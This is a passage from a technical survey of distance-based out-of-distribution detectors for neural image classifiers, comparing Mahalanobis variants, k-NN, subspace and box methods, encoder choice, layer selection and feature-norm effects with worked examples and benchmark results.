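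*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) discards the directions of smallest variance before inverting the covariance matrix. It keeps the leading eigenvectors that account for 99% of the total variance, or 95% if the variance falls off slowly from one eigenvector to the next. With three CLIP-type image encoders and four ID datasets, this beat both the plain Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The choice of cut-off can change a point's score. In the example, keeping 99% of the variance removes only the third feature. Keeping 95% would also remove the second, because the first accounts for 97% of the variance, and the point (0, 3) would then score 0.

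A second problem is that Σ is only an estimate. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc simulated the effect in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022). They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian with 2,000 features, and fitted the mean and covariance to 5,000 training points. The mean squared distance of the training points from the fitted model always equals the number of features, here 2,000. For new points from the same Gaussian, it is about 2,000 × 5,000/(5,000 − 2,000), or 3,300. The corresponding unsquared distances are about 45 and 58, so a threshold set on the training points would flag almost every new ID point. Setting the threshold on held-out data fixes the false alarms, but the model remains less sensitive to OOD points. Maciejewski and colleagues found that it could detect them only beyond a distance of 62, or 50 with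 20,000 training points.

Near-OOD inputs are the most likely to fall short of that distance. On real images, Maciejewski and colleagues compared separate, shared and diagonal covariance matrices and found that none was always best. Euclidean distance sometimes did better than Mahalanobis distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix raised the mean AUROC on near-OOD data from 68.8% to 79.8%, which suggests that a better matrix can help considerably.

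### Subtracting the distance to a background model

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the near-OOD failures to directions that carry no information about class. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the OOD images lay further out than the ID images along the 120 directions of largest variance. The two sets lay about equally far out along the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

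Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training vectors regardless of class and subtracts the squared distance to it:

RMDⱼ(*z*) = Dⱼ²(*z*) − D₀²(*z*).

The novelty score is again the smallest value over the classes. Suppose there are as many giraffes as horses, and the giraffes have mean (0, 10) and the same variances as the horses, 9 and 0.25. The background Gaussian then has mean (0, 5). Its variance is still 9 in the first feature but 25.25 in the second, where the class means differ.

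| Input | Squared distance to nearest class mean | Squared distance to background mean | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), an average horse | 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| (15, 0) | 25 | 25.99 | −0.99 |
| (0, 2.5) | 25 | 0.25 | 24.75 |

The plain distance gives the last two inputs the same novelty score. The relative distance ignores the first feature, because horses and giraffes vary in it equally. This helps if (15, 0) is a horse in odd light, but hurts if it is a new animal that differs from horses only in features that don't distinguish horses from giraffes.

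On networks trained from scratch, the AUROC rose on all three near-OOD benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tried:

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomic sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance improves greatly on the plain distance in two rows, but these gains mostly bring it level with the maximum softmax probability, which is simpler to compute. For a vision transformer pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was slightly better than the relative distance (94.4% against 93.1%). Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, which would leave little for the subtraction to correct. The relative distance was more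 stable while the genomics network trained. Its AUROC improved and then levelled off, whereas that of the plain distance dropped from 66.2% to 53.1% even as the classifier became more accurate.

### Scaling the features to length 1

Müller and Hein's correction, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector *z* to unit length, *z*/‖*z*‖, before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distance. Without scaling, vectors with a small norm tended to get a low novelty score in the SwinV2, whether they were ID or OOD. A plain black image activates few features, so its vector has a small norm. This helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance had missed simple synthetic images that other detectors caught. Counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure, the unscaled distance failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image with a SwinV2 and on 14 with a CLIP vision transformer, while the scaled distance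 failed on none with either model.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, scaling lowered the plain distance's mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. One network, a contrastively trained ResNet-50, improved from 95.5% to 44.5%, but without it the average gain would still be about 6.6 percentage points. Scaling helped the relative distance less, lowering its mean from 41.8% to 38.9%. Before scaling, the relative distance was only slightly better than the plain distance in this broader test, which suggests that subtracting a background model is mainly useful for near-OOD data or particular networks.

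Scaling made three networks worse, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Two of them were vision transformers whose norms were already well behaved. This fits the explanation that scaling works by correcting badly behaved norms, but also suggests that the norm can contain some useful information, which scaling discards.

The fit is still imperfect after scaling. With the SwinV2 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. With about 50 test images per class, false alarms scattered at random would come from roughly 900 classes, so some classes still produce more than their share.

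### Using the distances to all the classes

The detectors above use only the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that an ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD input tends to have more similar distances to all of them. They therefore subtract a multiple of the variance of the distances from the Mahalanobis++ score:

*s*(*z*) = minⱼ Dⱼ²(*z*) − α · Varⱼ[Dⱼ²(*z*)].

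Suppose one input has squared distances of 4 to the horses and 20 to the giraffes, and another has 4 and 8. The nearest distance is the same, but the variances are 64 and 4. With α = 0.05, the scores are 0.8 and 3.8, so the second input counts as more novel.

The variance is of little use by itself. An input with squared distances of 104 and 120 also has a variance of 64, although it is far from both classes. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, the variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%. Adding it to Mahalanobis++ reduced the mean FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7% on ImageNet, from 70.3% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.6% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10.

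These gains are modest and depend on α, which Kim and Yoon tuned on a validation set that includes OOD images. The best value was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the network. Raising α to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 92.8% to 89.3%.

Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class gather around their mean late in training and the class means spread out evenly. Spreading *C* class means evenly requires at least *C* − 1 dimensions. The AUROC gains on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are consistent with this explanation. They were about 1.2 points on two networks with more than 1,000 features, but only 0.3 points on a vision transformer with 768.

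### Subspaces and boxes

A detector can also describe the region that the training data occupy without fitting a Gaussian. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, fit a flat subspace to the training vectors. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix of data, gives *k* perpendicular unit vectors, where *k* is now a number of dimensions, not of neighbours. The user chooses *k* so that these directions account for a set share of the variance. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix *V*, the closest point to *z* in the subspace is *VV*ᵀ*z*, and the novelty score is the length of what remains:

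*s*(*z*) = ‖*z* − *VV*ᵀ*z*‖.

If we use only the horses' original two features and set *k* = 1, the subspace is the first axis, so the point (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the point (0, 3) has a residual of 3. ReMaD discards the directions in which this residual is measured, so it treats as noise the variation that the residual method treats as a sign of novelty. Which method is right depends on whether OOD inputs deviate in those directions more than new ID inputs do.

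A residual cannot detect unusual positions inside the subspace. The point (300, 0) also scores 0, although its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 100. An input halfway between two class means scores 0 too if the subspace contains both means. Sjögren and Trygg therefore describe a second score, the Mahalanobis distance within the subspace, which would detect the point at (300, 0). Neither score needs class labels, so both work for networks that predict a quantity instead of a class.

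Boxes are simpler still. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. For a new input, the detector counts the features that fall outside these limits, and the novelty score is the smallest count over the clusters of the predicted class:

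*s*(*x*) = min over clusters *c* of #{*i* : φᵢ(*x*) < L꜀ᵢ or φᵢ(*x*) > U꜀ᵢ}.

Here φᵢ(*x*) is the value of feature *i*, and L and U are the lower and upper limits. Earlier box methods only accepted or rejected an input, while a count lets the user adjust the threshold. Yahiaoui and colleagues also include features from the convolutional layers, such as the share of image positions where each filter is active.

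Suppose the horses' box runs from −6 to 6 in the first feature and from −1 to 1 in the second. The point (3, 0) scores 0, while (0, 3) and (0, 300) both score 1, because the count ignores how far a feature is outside its limits. Points in the box's corners also score 0, though there may be no training data there. With 512 uncorrelated features, an input two standard deviations from the mean in every feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 45, about twice that of a typical ID input, but it would score 0 if the box extended two standard deviations each way. Dividing each class into tight clusters reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

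### Fitted models and nearest neighbours compared

The clearest advantage of a fitted model is its small size. The figures below are for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at four bytes per number.

| Detector | What it stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, full reference set | 1.28 million vectors | 10.5 GB |
| k-NN, 1% sample | 12,800 vectors | 0.1 GB |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 means and one matrix | 0.025 GB |
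| Subspace | up to 2,048 directions | up to 0.017 GB |
| Boxes, one per class | 2,000 lists of limits | 0.016 GB |

Keeping only a 1% sample of the training data removes most of the difference in memory use, so saving memory is a strong reason to use a fitted model only when sampling would lose small groups that matter.

Fitted models should also be faster than k-NN, although Sun and colleagues measured a longer time for their Mahalanobis detector. Applying the Mahalanobis formula separately to 1,000 classes takes about 1,000 × 2,048² = 4.2 billion multiplications per image, more than the 2.6 billion of an exact neighbour search. But the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the features, as Bolluyt and Comaniciu note. Transforming the class means in advance and each new input once reduces the work to about 6 million multiplications per image. The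 longer time may therefore be due more to the implementation than to the method.

The Mahalanobis detector models each class as a single ellipsoidal cloud, with the same shape for every class, whereas k-NN can follow other shapes if it has enough data nearby. The simpler model often works better in practice. Mahalanobis++ had a lower mean FPR95 than k-NN on all 44 of Müller and Hein's networks, averaging 34.9% against 48.9%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, however, Kim and Yoon measured 49.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 45.7% for k-NN. This may be partly because CIFAR-10 has about four times as many training images per class as ImageNet, but the networks also differed.

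All of these detectors are easy to update as long as the encoder stays the same. A k-NN detector only has to add the new vectors, which can shorten existing distances but never lengthen them. Lee and colleagues add a class to the Mahalanobis detector by computing its mean and giving its covariance a weight of 1/(*C* + 1) in the shared matrix, where *C* is the previous number of classes. This changes the distances to all the old classes, so the threshold needs resetting. The rule also ignores class size, so if a detector fitted to 4,000 horses gained a class of 40 giraffes, those 40 images would determine half of the new matrix. With boxes, a new image only widens the limits it exceeds. But a single elephant in the folder of horses could widen them enough to admit other elephants, and correcting this would require going back to the training images.

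## What the network's features keep and lose

Every distance described so far depends on an input only through its feature vector. If the encoder discards the difference between elephants and horses, neither the k-NN distance nor the Mahalanobis distance can recover it. Changing the encoder can improve detection more than changing the distance formula. In Ren and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as ID, subtracting a background model raised the AUROC by 6 percentage points, while keeping the plain Mahalanobis distance and switching to a pre-trained vision transformer raised it by nearly 20.

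### Identical features, identical scores

Write φ(*x*) for the feature vector of an input *x*. Any novelty score computed from it has the form *s*(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*)), where the function *g* can be arbitrarily complicated and can use the whole reference set. If an elephant *x*′ has the same feature vector as a horse *x*, then

*s*(*x*′) = *g*(φ(*x*′)) = *g*(φ(*x*)) = *s*(*x*).

Every distance computed on these features gives the elephant and the horse equal values, so any threshold that flags the elephant also flags the horse, and using several distances doesn't help. Li and colleagues note that scores based on the logits also fail, because the final layer computes the logits from the penultimate-layer features.

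Two photographs rarely have exactly the same feature vector, but similar vectors get similar scores. For the k-NN distance *r*, the triangle inequality gives

|*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′)| ≤ ‖*z* − *z*′‖.

On the circle used earlier, the horse at 15 degrees scored 0.087 and the threshold was 0.347. An elephant one degree away from that horse can score at most 0.105, so it is accepted as a horse. The Mahalanobis distance can magnify a small difference by a factor of at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the training data in any direction. It can therefore detect an elephant very close to the horses only if the elephant differs from them in a direction in which horses hardly vary.

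A similar limit applies to whole populations. Let δ be the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the probability that an ID vector falls in the region and the probability that an OOD vector does. A detector flags inputs whose feature vectors fall in some region, so its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most δ. If δ is 0.3, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches at most 35% of OOD inputs, even if a person could tell every OOD image from the ID images.

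### What a classifier has to keep

The softmax probabilities of a classifier with *C* classes depend only on the differences between its logits, which depend on at most *C* − 1 directions in feature space. A network that distinguishes horses from giraffes with 512 features therefore uses only one direction for its output. The classification loss does not directly train the other 511 directions to carry information. In practice they often carry a lot, which helps distance-based detectors, but this information may not include what distinguishes an elephant from horses and giraffes.

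Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three classes of CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but telling cats from trucks doesn't require any of the features that tell cats from dogs. With dogs as the OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A low AUROC could also mean that the features contain the difference but the Mahalanobis distance does not capture it. To separate these two explanations, Li and colleagues trained an oracle for each of four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled feature vectors of both ID and OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes outside the usual 1,000, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. The term is a little too strong, because a classifier with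 a curved boundary might do better. But the oracle learns from OOD examples, which a real detector lacks, so its failures are good evidence that the encoder has lost much of the difference.

Designers discard some information on purpose. A classifier should recognise a horse wherever it stands, so they build networks whose features change little when the horse moves. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that if a model is invariant to some kind of change, a detector that uses only its features will miss shifts of that kind. A few black pixels can be obvious in an image but barely affect its features.

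A more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better encoder for detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained in different ways, using 21 detectors. Among the most accurate versions, advanced augmentation and regularisation made OOD detection worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call this decline slight and give MixUp and CutMix, which train the network on blends of images, as examples of these methods. Training on blends may make inputs that fall between classes look familiar to the network, but the averages over 21 detectors can't confirm this.

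### Pulling the classes together

Supervised contrastive learning trains the encoder on similarities between images. For an image *i* in a training batch, let *P* be the set of other images of the same class, and let *u* denote vectors of length 1. The loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/|*P*|) Σₚ log [ exp(uᵢ·uₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(uᵢ·uₐ/τ) ],

where *p* runs over *P*, *a* runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.1 in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. Suppose the batch contains a horse *i*, another horse with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, and one giraffe. If the giraffe's similarity to *i* is 0.8, the loss is 0.31, and if it is 0.5, the loss is 0.02. Training therefore pushes giraffes away from horses as well as pulling horses together.

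Contrastive training greatly improved Sun and colleagues' k-NN detector on average:

| ID data | OOD data | FPR95, standard training | FPR95, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of five sets | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | Average of four sets | 54.68% | 38.47% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.77% | 30.18% |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 68.88% | 48.99% |
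| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 78.15% | 59.15% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 10.90% | 15.55% |

The new loss may not account for all of the improvement, because on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the standard one for 100. The improvement was also uneven, and detection of Textures got worse. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, a much harder test, the contrastive network trained on CIFAR-10 still had an FPR95 of 38.8%.

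Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite effect with CenterLoss, another way of tightening classes. CenterLoss adds a term to the usual classification loss that penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and its class centre. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and tested OOD detection on SVHN, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise. The average AUROC was 93.66% with CenterLoss and 94.83% without, although classification was slightly more accurate with it (93.4% against 93.1%).

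This is weak evidence, because Ray compared only one run of each version. In five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without CenterLoss vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the reported effect. The novelty score also came from a small network rather than directly from a distance. The network was trained on ID images, noise and 5,000 SVHN images, and it combined the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the class means and the classifier's uncertainty.

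Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the gains from contrastive training. CenterLoss only pulls images towards the centre of their own class, while the classification loss separates the classes. Tightening a class helps only if novel inputs stay outside it. Suppose horses are typically 4 units from their class centre and elephants are 8 units from it. If training halves the distance for horses alone, elephants become easier to detect. If it halves both distances, the ranking stays the same, and if it shrinks the elephants' distance by a larger factor than the horses', detection gets worse. Neither method trains on elephants, so the outcome depends on which features elephants share with horses.

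The effect of tight classes also depends on the detector. Ray suggests that very tight classes make inverting the covariance matrix unreliable, which would harm the Mahalanobis distance but not k-NN. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on class centres and class boundaries did better on networks with tighter classes, while some other scores did better on networks with looser classes. They also cite Harun and colleagues, who controlled tightness during training and found that tighter classes helped OOD detection but made the network generalise less well to new data.

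### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to nearly the same feature vector, such as when it gives images of elephants almost the same features as images of horses. It differs from neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean. A network can cluster horses this way and still map elephants somewhere else.

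Two methods from 2020 try to prevent this during training. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* introduced DUQ, and *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* introduced SNGP. Both aim for an encoder that roughly preserves distances between inputs:

*a*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *x*′‖, with *a* > 0.

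A lower bound on how much the features change relative to the input rules out feature collapse, and an upper bound prevents tiny input changes from having large effects. DUQ classifies an input by its distance to a learned centre for each class. It encourages sensitivity to the input by penalising the network when the gradient of the class scores with respect to the input has a length far from 1. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch distances, and its final layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

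The lower bound can be very weak. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction *h*(*x*) to their input *x*. If *h* stretches distances by a factor of at most *c* < 1, each block preserves at least 1 − *c* of any distance. With *c* = 0.9, the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 are guaranteed to preserve only about 10⁻⁸ of the original distance. The bound also cannot hold for every possible image if the encoder reduces 3,072 numbers to 512, because any continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one sends some distinct points to the same point. It could still hold on a smaller set that contains the natural images.

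The bounds apply to pixel distances between images, which are large when a horse moves across the frame. Preserving these distances keeps the network from giving elephants and horses the same features, but doesn't ensure that an elephant is further from the reference set than a horse in an unusual position.

Postels and colleagues later found that methods of this kind work on realistic images and detect OOD inputs well, but that their uncertainty estimates become unreliable under distribution shift (*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2022). Recent comparisons mostly use other encoders. For example, none of the eight supervised networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in 2026 was a DUQ or SNGP model.

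### Which layer to measure

Each block of a network computes its output from the previous block's output, so two inputs with identical outputs after one block have identical outputs after every later block. Earlier layers therefore contain at least as much information about the input as later ones, but distances measured there have more of the faults of pixel distances.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested how detection in chest X-rays depends on the layer used. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then added a grey square or a white ring to held-out scans and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. Earlier layers detected the squares better, and the last hidden layer, where most studies measure the distance, did poorly.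 The ring was easiest to detect at a different depth from the squares. When they weighted the layers to detect one artefact as well as possible, detection of the other got worse.

They then tried two real shifts. For the first, they trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using scans without medical devices, and tested them on patients with pacemakers. For the second, they trained on men and tested on women. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance:

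| OOD scans | Network | Last hidden layer | Sum of all layers | Sum without last layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 57.1% | 64.5% | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 55.8% | 66.0% | 67.4% | 76.4% |
| Women | ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Women | VGG16 | 55.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

A pacemaker is visible in an X-ray, but the last hidden layer's features barely reflect it, probably because seeing a pacemaker does little to help the network detect fluid. The results in the last column can't be achieved in practice, because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD scans to choose the best layer. Leaving out the last layer achieves much of the improvement and requires no OOD data once that choice has been made.

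Anthony and Kamnitsas average each feature over all positions in the image, which can also hide small objects. With 7 by 7 positions, a feature that rises by 10 at one position raises the average by only 0.2. They found that detection generally improved after a ReLU, which discards information by replacing negative values with zero. A likely explanation is that, without the ReLU, positive and negative responses at different positions cancel out in the average.

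They propose running a separate detector on each of four stages of the network and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. On a combined test with both shifts, the average of the detection rate and the share of in-distribution scans accepted was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum of layers. They describe this result as an upper bound because they tuned the thresholds on the same two shifts.

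Ray's experiment also suggests that layers differ in what they detect. Adding features from an earlier layer raised the average AUROC from 92.70% to 93.66%. It helped with SVHN (89.9% to 91.6%), which differs from CIFAR-10 in appearance as well as content, but not with the CIFAR-100 classes (89.7% to 89.6%). Both versions used CenterLoss and Ray ran each only once, so the experiment only mildly supports the X-ray results.

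### Whether distance answers the right question

Li and colleagues object to feature-based detection even when the encoder keeps the relevant information. A distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, whereas the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. A detector can therefore miss an out-of-distribution dog whose features resemble a cat's, or wrongly flag an in-distribution horse because it was photographed from above and its features are unusual.

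They argue that one cannot choose the right directions in feature space for a detector without knowing the OOD data. When they kept only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

A one-dimensional example from their paper shows that even a perfect model of the ID data may not give the best detector. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The distance from the true ID mean has an AUROC of 85.5%, because an ID value of −2 gets the same distance as a typical OOD value of 2. If we move the model's mean far to the left, the model fits the ID data terribly, but the distance now ranks values from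 left to right and the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

If the OOD mean in the same example were −2 instead of 2, the badly placed model would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while the correct one would still have 85.5%. So fitting the ID data well is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where the OOD data will be. The objection is right that no detector works for every kind of novelty, but this limit isn't specific to distances. Jaziri and colleagues cite proofs that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the methods allowed or about how ID and OOD data are related.

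Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to the objection and calls his findings complementary to it. He traced one apparent failure to a mistake in a test on office documents, which counted memos as OOD although the network had trained on memos and the reference data still contained them. The AUROC of the k-NN distance rose from 63.4% to 92.4% after he removed the memos and retrained the network. However, he screened 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets for signs of this mistake and found them only in CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, where he attributes them to the difficulty of the pair. Such mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' results.

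His memo example also shows why an oracle's score is not a fair target for a detector. A linear classifier trained with labels separated the memos from the other documents perfectly, even though the network had trained on the memos, so they were not novel. Part of the oracle's advantage over a detector comes from being told in advance what to look for.

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based detectors were better than confidence-based ones at finding OOD inputs but worse at finding inputs that the network would misclassify. A distance may therefore be the wrong tool for preventing misdiagnoses, even when it identifies OOD scans correctly.

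### Encoders trained on much more data

A detector can use features from a different network than the classifier it monitors. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels. Neither was trained only to separate the user's classes, so their features are more likely to distinguish elephants from horses. The reference set still defines what counts as in-distribution. If it contains only horses and giraffes, an elephant is OOD even if the encoder was trained on thousands of elephant images.

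Detection improves with larger encoders, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes and training methods on ImageNet-OOD. With the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best detector did worse still. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' set of images that people had wrongly accepted into ImageNet, the lowest FPR95 was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. More than half of these images show a close relative of an ImageNet class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument, and they remain difficult for every encoder tested.

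CLIP can also compare an image with words. A detector can compute the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for each class name, divide by a constant such as 0.01 and apply the softmax function. This needs no training images, but the probabilities of the familiar classes still sum to 1, so some detectors add names from outside the user's classes. If an image of an elephant has a similarity of 0.24 to "horse", 0.20 to "giraffe" and 0.32 to "elephant", adding "elephant" to the list lowers the combined probability of "horse" and "giraffe" from 1 to 0.0003. The improvement depends on having a suitable word in the list.

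Benchmarks may overstate the benefit of these encoders. The OOD images in benchmarks mostly show animals, objects and scenes that are common on the internet, so the encoders have probably already learned features for them. The encoders may do less well on inputs that are rare online, such as scans from a new medical device.

### Inputs altered on purpose

The tests above use images that nobody designed to evade detection. Someone who deliberately alters an input may be able to give it the features of familiar data, even though a person would still see something new. No distance computed from those features can then flag it. Conversely, Jaziri and colleagues note that a deliberate alteration too small to notice in the image can change the features drastically, and a distance may detect that. A low FPR95 on natural images is therefore not evidence that a detector can withstand someone who is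 trying to fool it.

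## What a distance formula leaves out

Even when the encoder keeps the difference between elephants and horses, the formula that turns feature vectors into a score can discard it. Small examples show what each formula described so far ignores about where the training data lie.

### Length and direction

Take the six reference vectors on the circle again, with horses at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and giraffes at 90, 100 and 110, but give each a length of 10 instead of 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors at an angle θ is

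‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2‖*u*‖‖*v*‖ cos θ,

so it mixes length with direction. Suppose a new elephant has a vector of length 3 at 55 degrees, and a new horse has one of length 20 at 15 degrees. The elephant is 35 degrees from its nearest neighbours, at a distance of √(9 + 100 − 60 cos 35°) = 7.74. The horse is only 5 degrees from its nearest neighbours, but at a distance of √(400 + 100 − 400 cos 5°) = 10.08. The horse therefore gets the higher novelty score. No direction would have helped it, because a vector of length 20 is always at least 10 away from a vector of length 10.

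Scaling every vector to length 1 corrects the order, giving 0.601 for the elephant and 0.087 for the horse. Sun and colleagues found that scaling lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%, with their contrastively trained ResNet-50. FPR95 must therefore have been about 99.5% without scaling, which is worse than the 95% that random guessing would give. On this network, ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

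The effect may be smaller on other networks, since the contrastive loss compares only directions and doesn't directly control the lengths. But *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses a different kind of density estimate and also reports a substantial improvement from scaling on far-OOD data. It points out that a perfect picture of a cat could count as OOD just because its feature norm is unusually high, as happened to the horse of length 20.

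Scaling can make the detector miss an image whose vector is unusually short. Suppose a nearly empty image activates the network so weakly that its vector has a length of only 0.3. If the vector points at 15 degrees, its scaled score is 0.087, the same as the horse's, and it passes. This can happen only if the vector's direction looks familiar, which may be uncommon for very simple images. In the tests on synthetic images described earlier, scaling removed the Mahalanobis distance's failures and did not add any.

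How well a feature vector's length indicates novelty depends on the network. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that training forces the encoder to produce long vectors for the training images, so unseen images tend to have shorter ones, but it adds that unrecognisable images can still activate a network strongly. Müller and Hein found pretrained ImageNet networks on which OOD vectors could be longer than ID vectors. They also multiplied the OOD vectors of a SwinV2 by a constant, which changes their length but not their direction. The unscaled Mahalanobis distance detected the lengthened vectors better and the shortened ones worse, so on that network it partly measured length.

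The training loss also matters. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two losses and compared the feature norms of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The two sets of norms overlapped heavily with the standard softmax loss, but very little with a loss whose logits are cosines, which makes the output independent of the norm. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images, the norm fell as the share of SVHN rose.

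They also argue mathematically that the norm is proportional to the probability of being ID, but the argument equates the denominators of two proportional fractions, which isn't valid in general. The experiments are better evidence, and they support using the norm as a separate score alongside a distance, at least for networks trained with this loss.

### The shape of a class

The Mahalanobis distance describes a class by its mean and covariance, and classes with very different shapes can share both. Suppose standing horses form a tight cluster at (−3, 0) and horses lying down form another of the same size at (3, 0). The mean is (0, 0), where there are no horses. A new animal at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while the centre of each cluster has a distance of about 1. The k-NN distance avoids this error because the new animal is about 3 away from its nearest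 neighbours.

Fitting a separate Gaussian to each cluster would also solve the problem. Müller and Hein note that such mixture models have worked on small datasets when the network's training was also changed, but that attempts to apply them to already trained ImageNet networks have not yet succeeded.

The k-NN distance has a different weakness because it weights all directions equally, whatever the shape of the class. Suppose the horses form a single cloud with variances of 9 and 0.25, and the training examples extend to 6 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The points (7.5, 0) and (0, 2.5) are then both 1.5 from the nearest training example, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.5 and 5.

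If the horses' features were Gaussian, about 1 new horse in 80 would be at least 2.5 standard deviations from the mean in the first feature, but only about 1 in 1.7 million would be at least 5 standard deviations from the mean in the second. Under that assumption, the first point could well be a horse, but the second almost certainly isn't. However, Müller and Hein plotted the training features of two transformers along three directions and found far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, so a horse at 5 standard deviations may be less rare than this calculation implies.

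Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before searching for neighbours would help here. The training data would then extend to 2 in both features, and the two points would lie at 2.5 and 5, so their distances to the nearest example would be 0.5 and 3. However, like the Mahalanobis distance, this scaling magnifies noise in features that hardly vary.

Which weakness harms detection more depends on the network. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) tested both distances on four networks, with ImageNet as ID, in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The figures are averages over five OOD datasets.

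| Network | FPR95, k-NN | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| RegNet | 31.3% | 32.2% |
| MobileNet | 74.2% | 64.9% |
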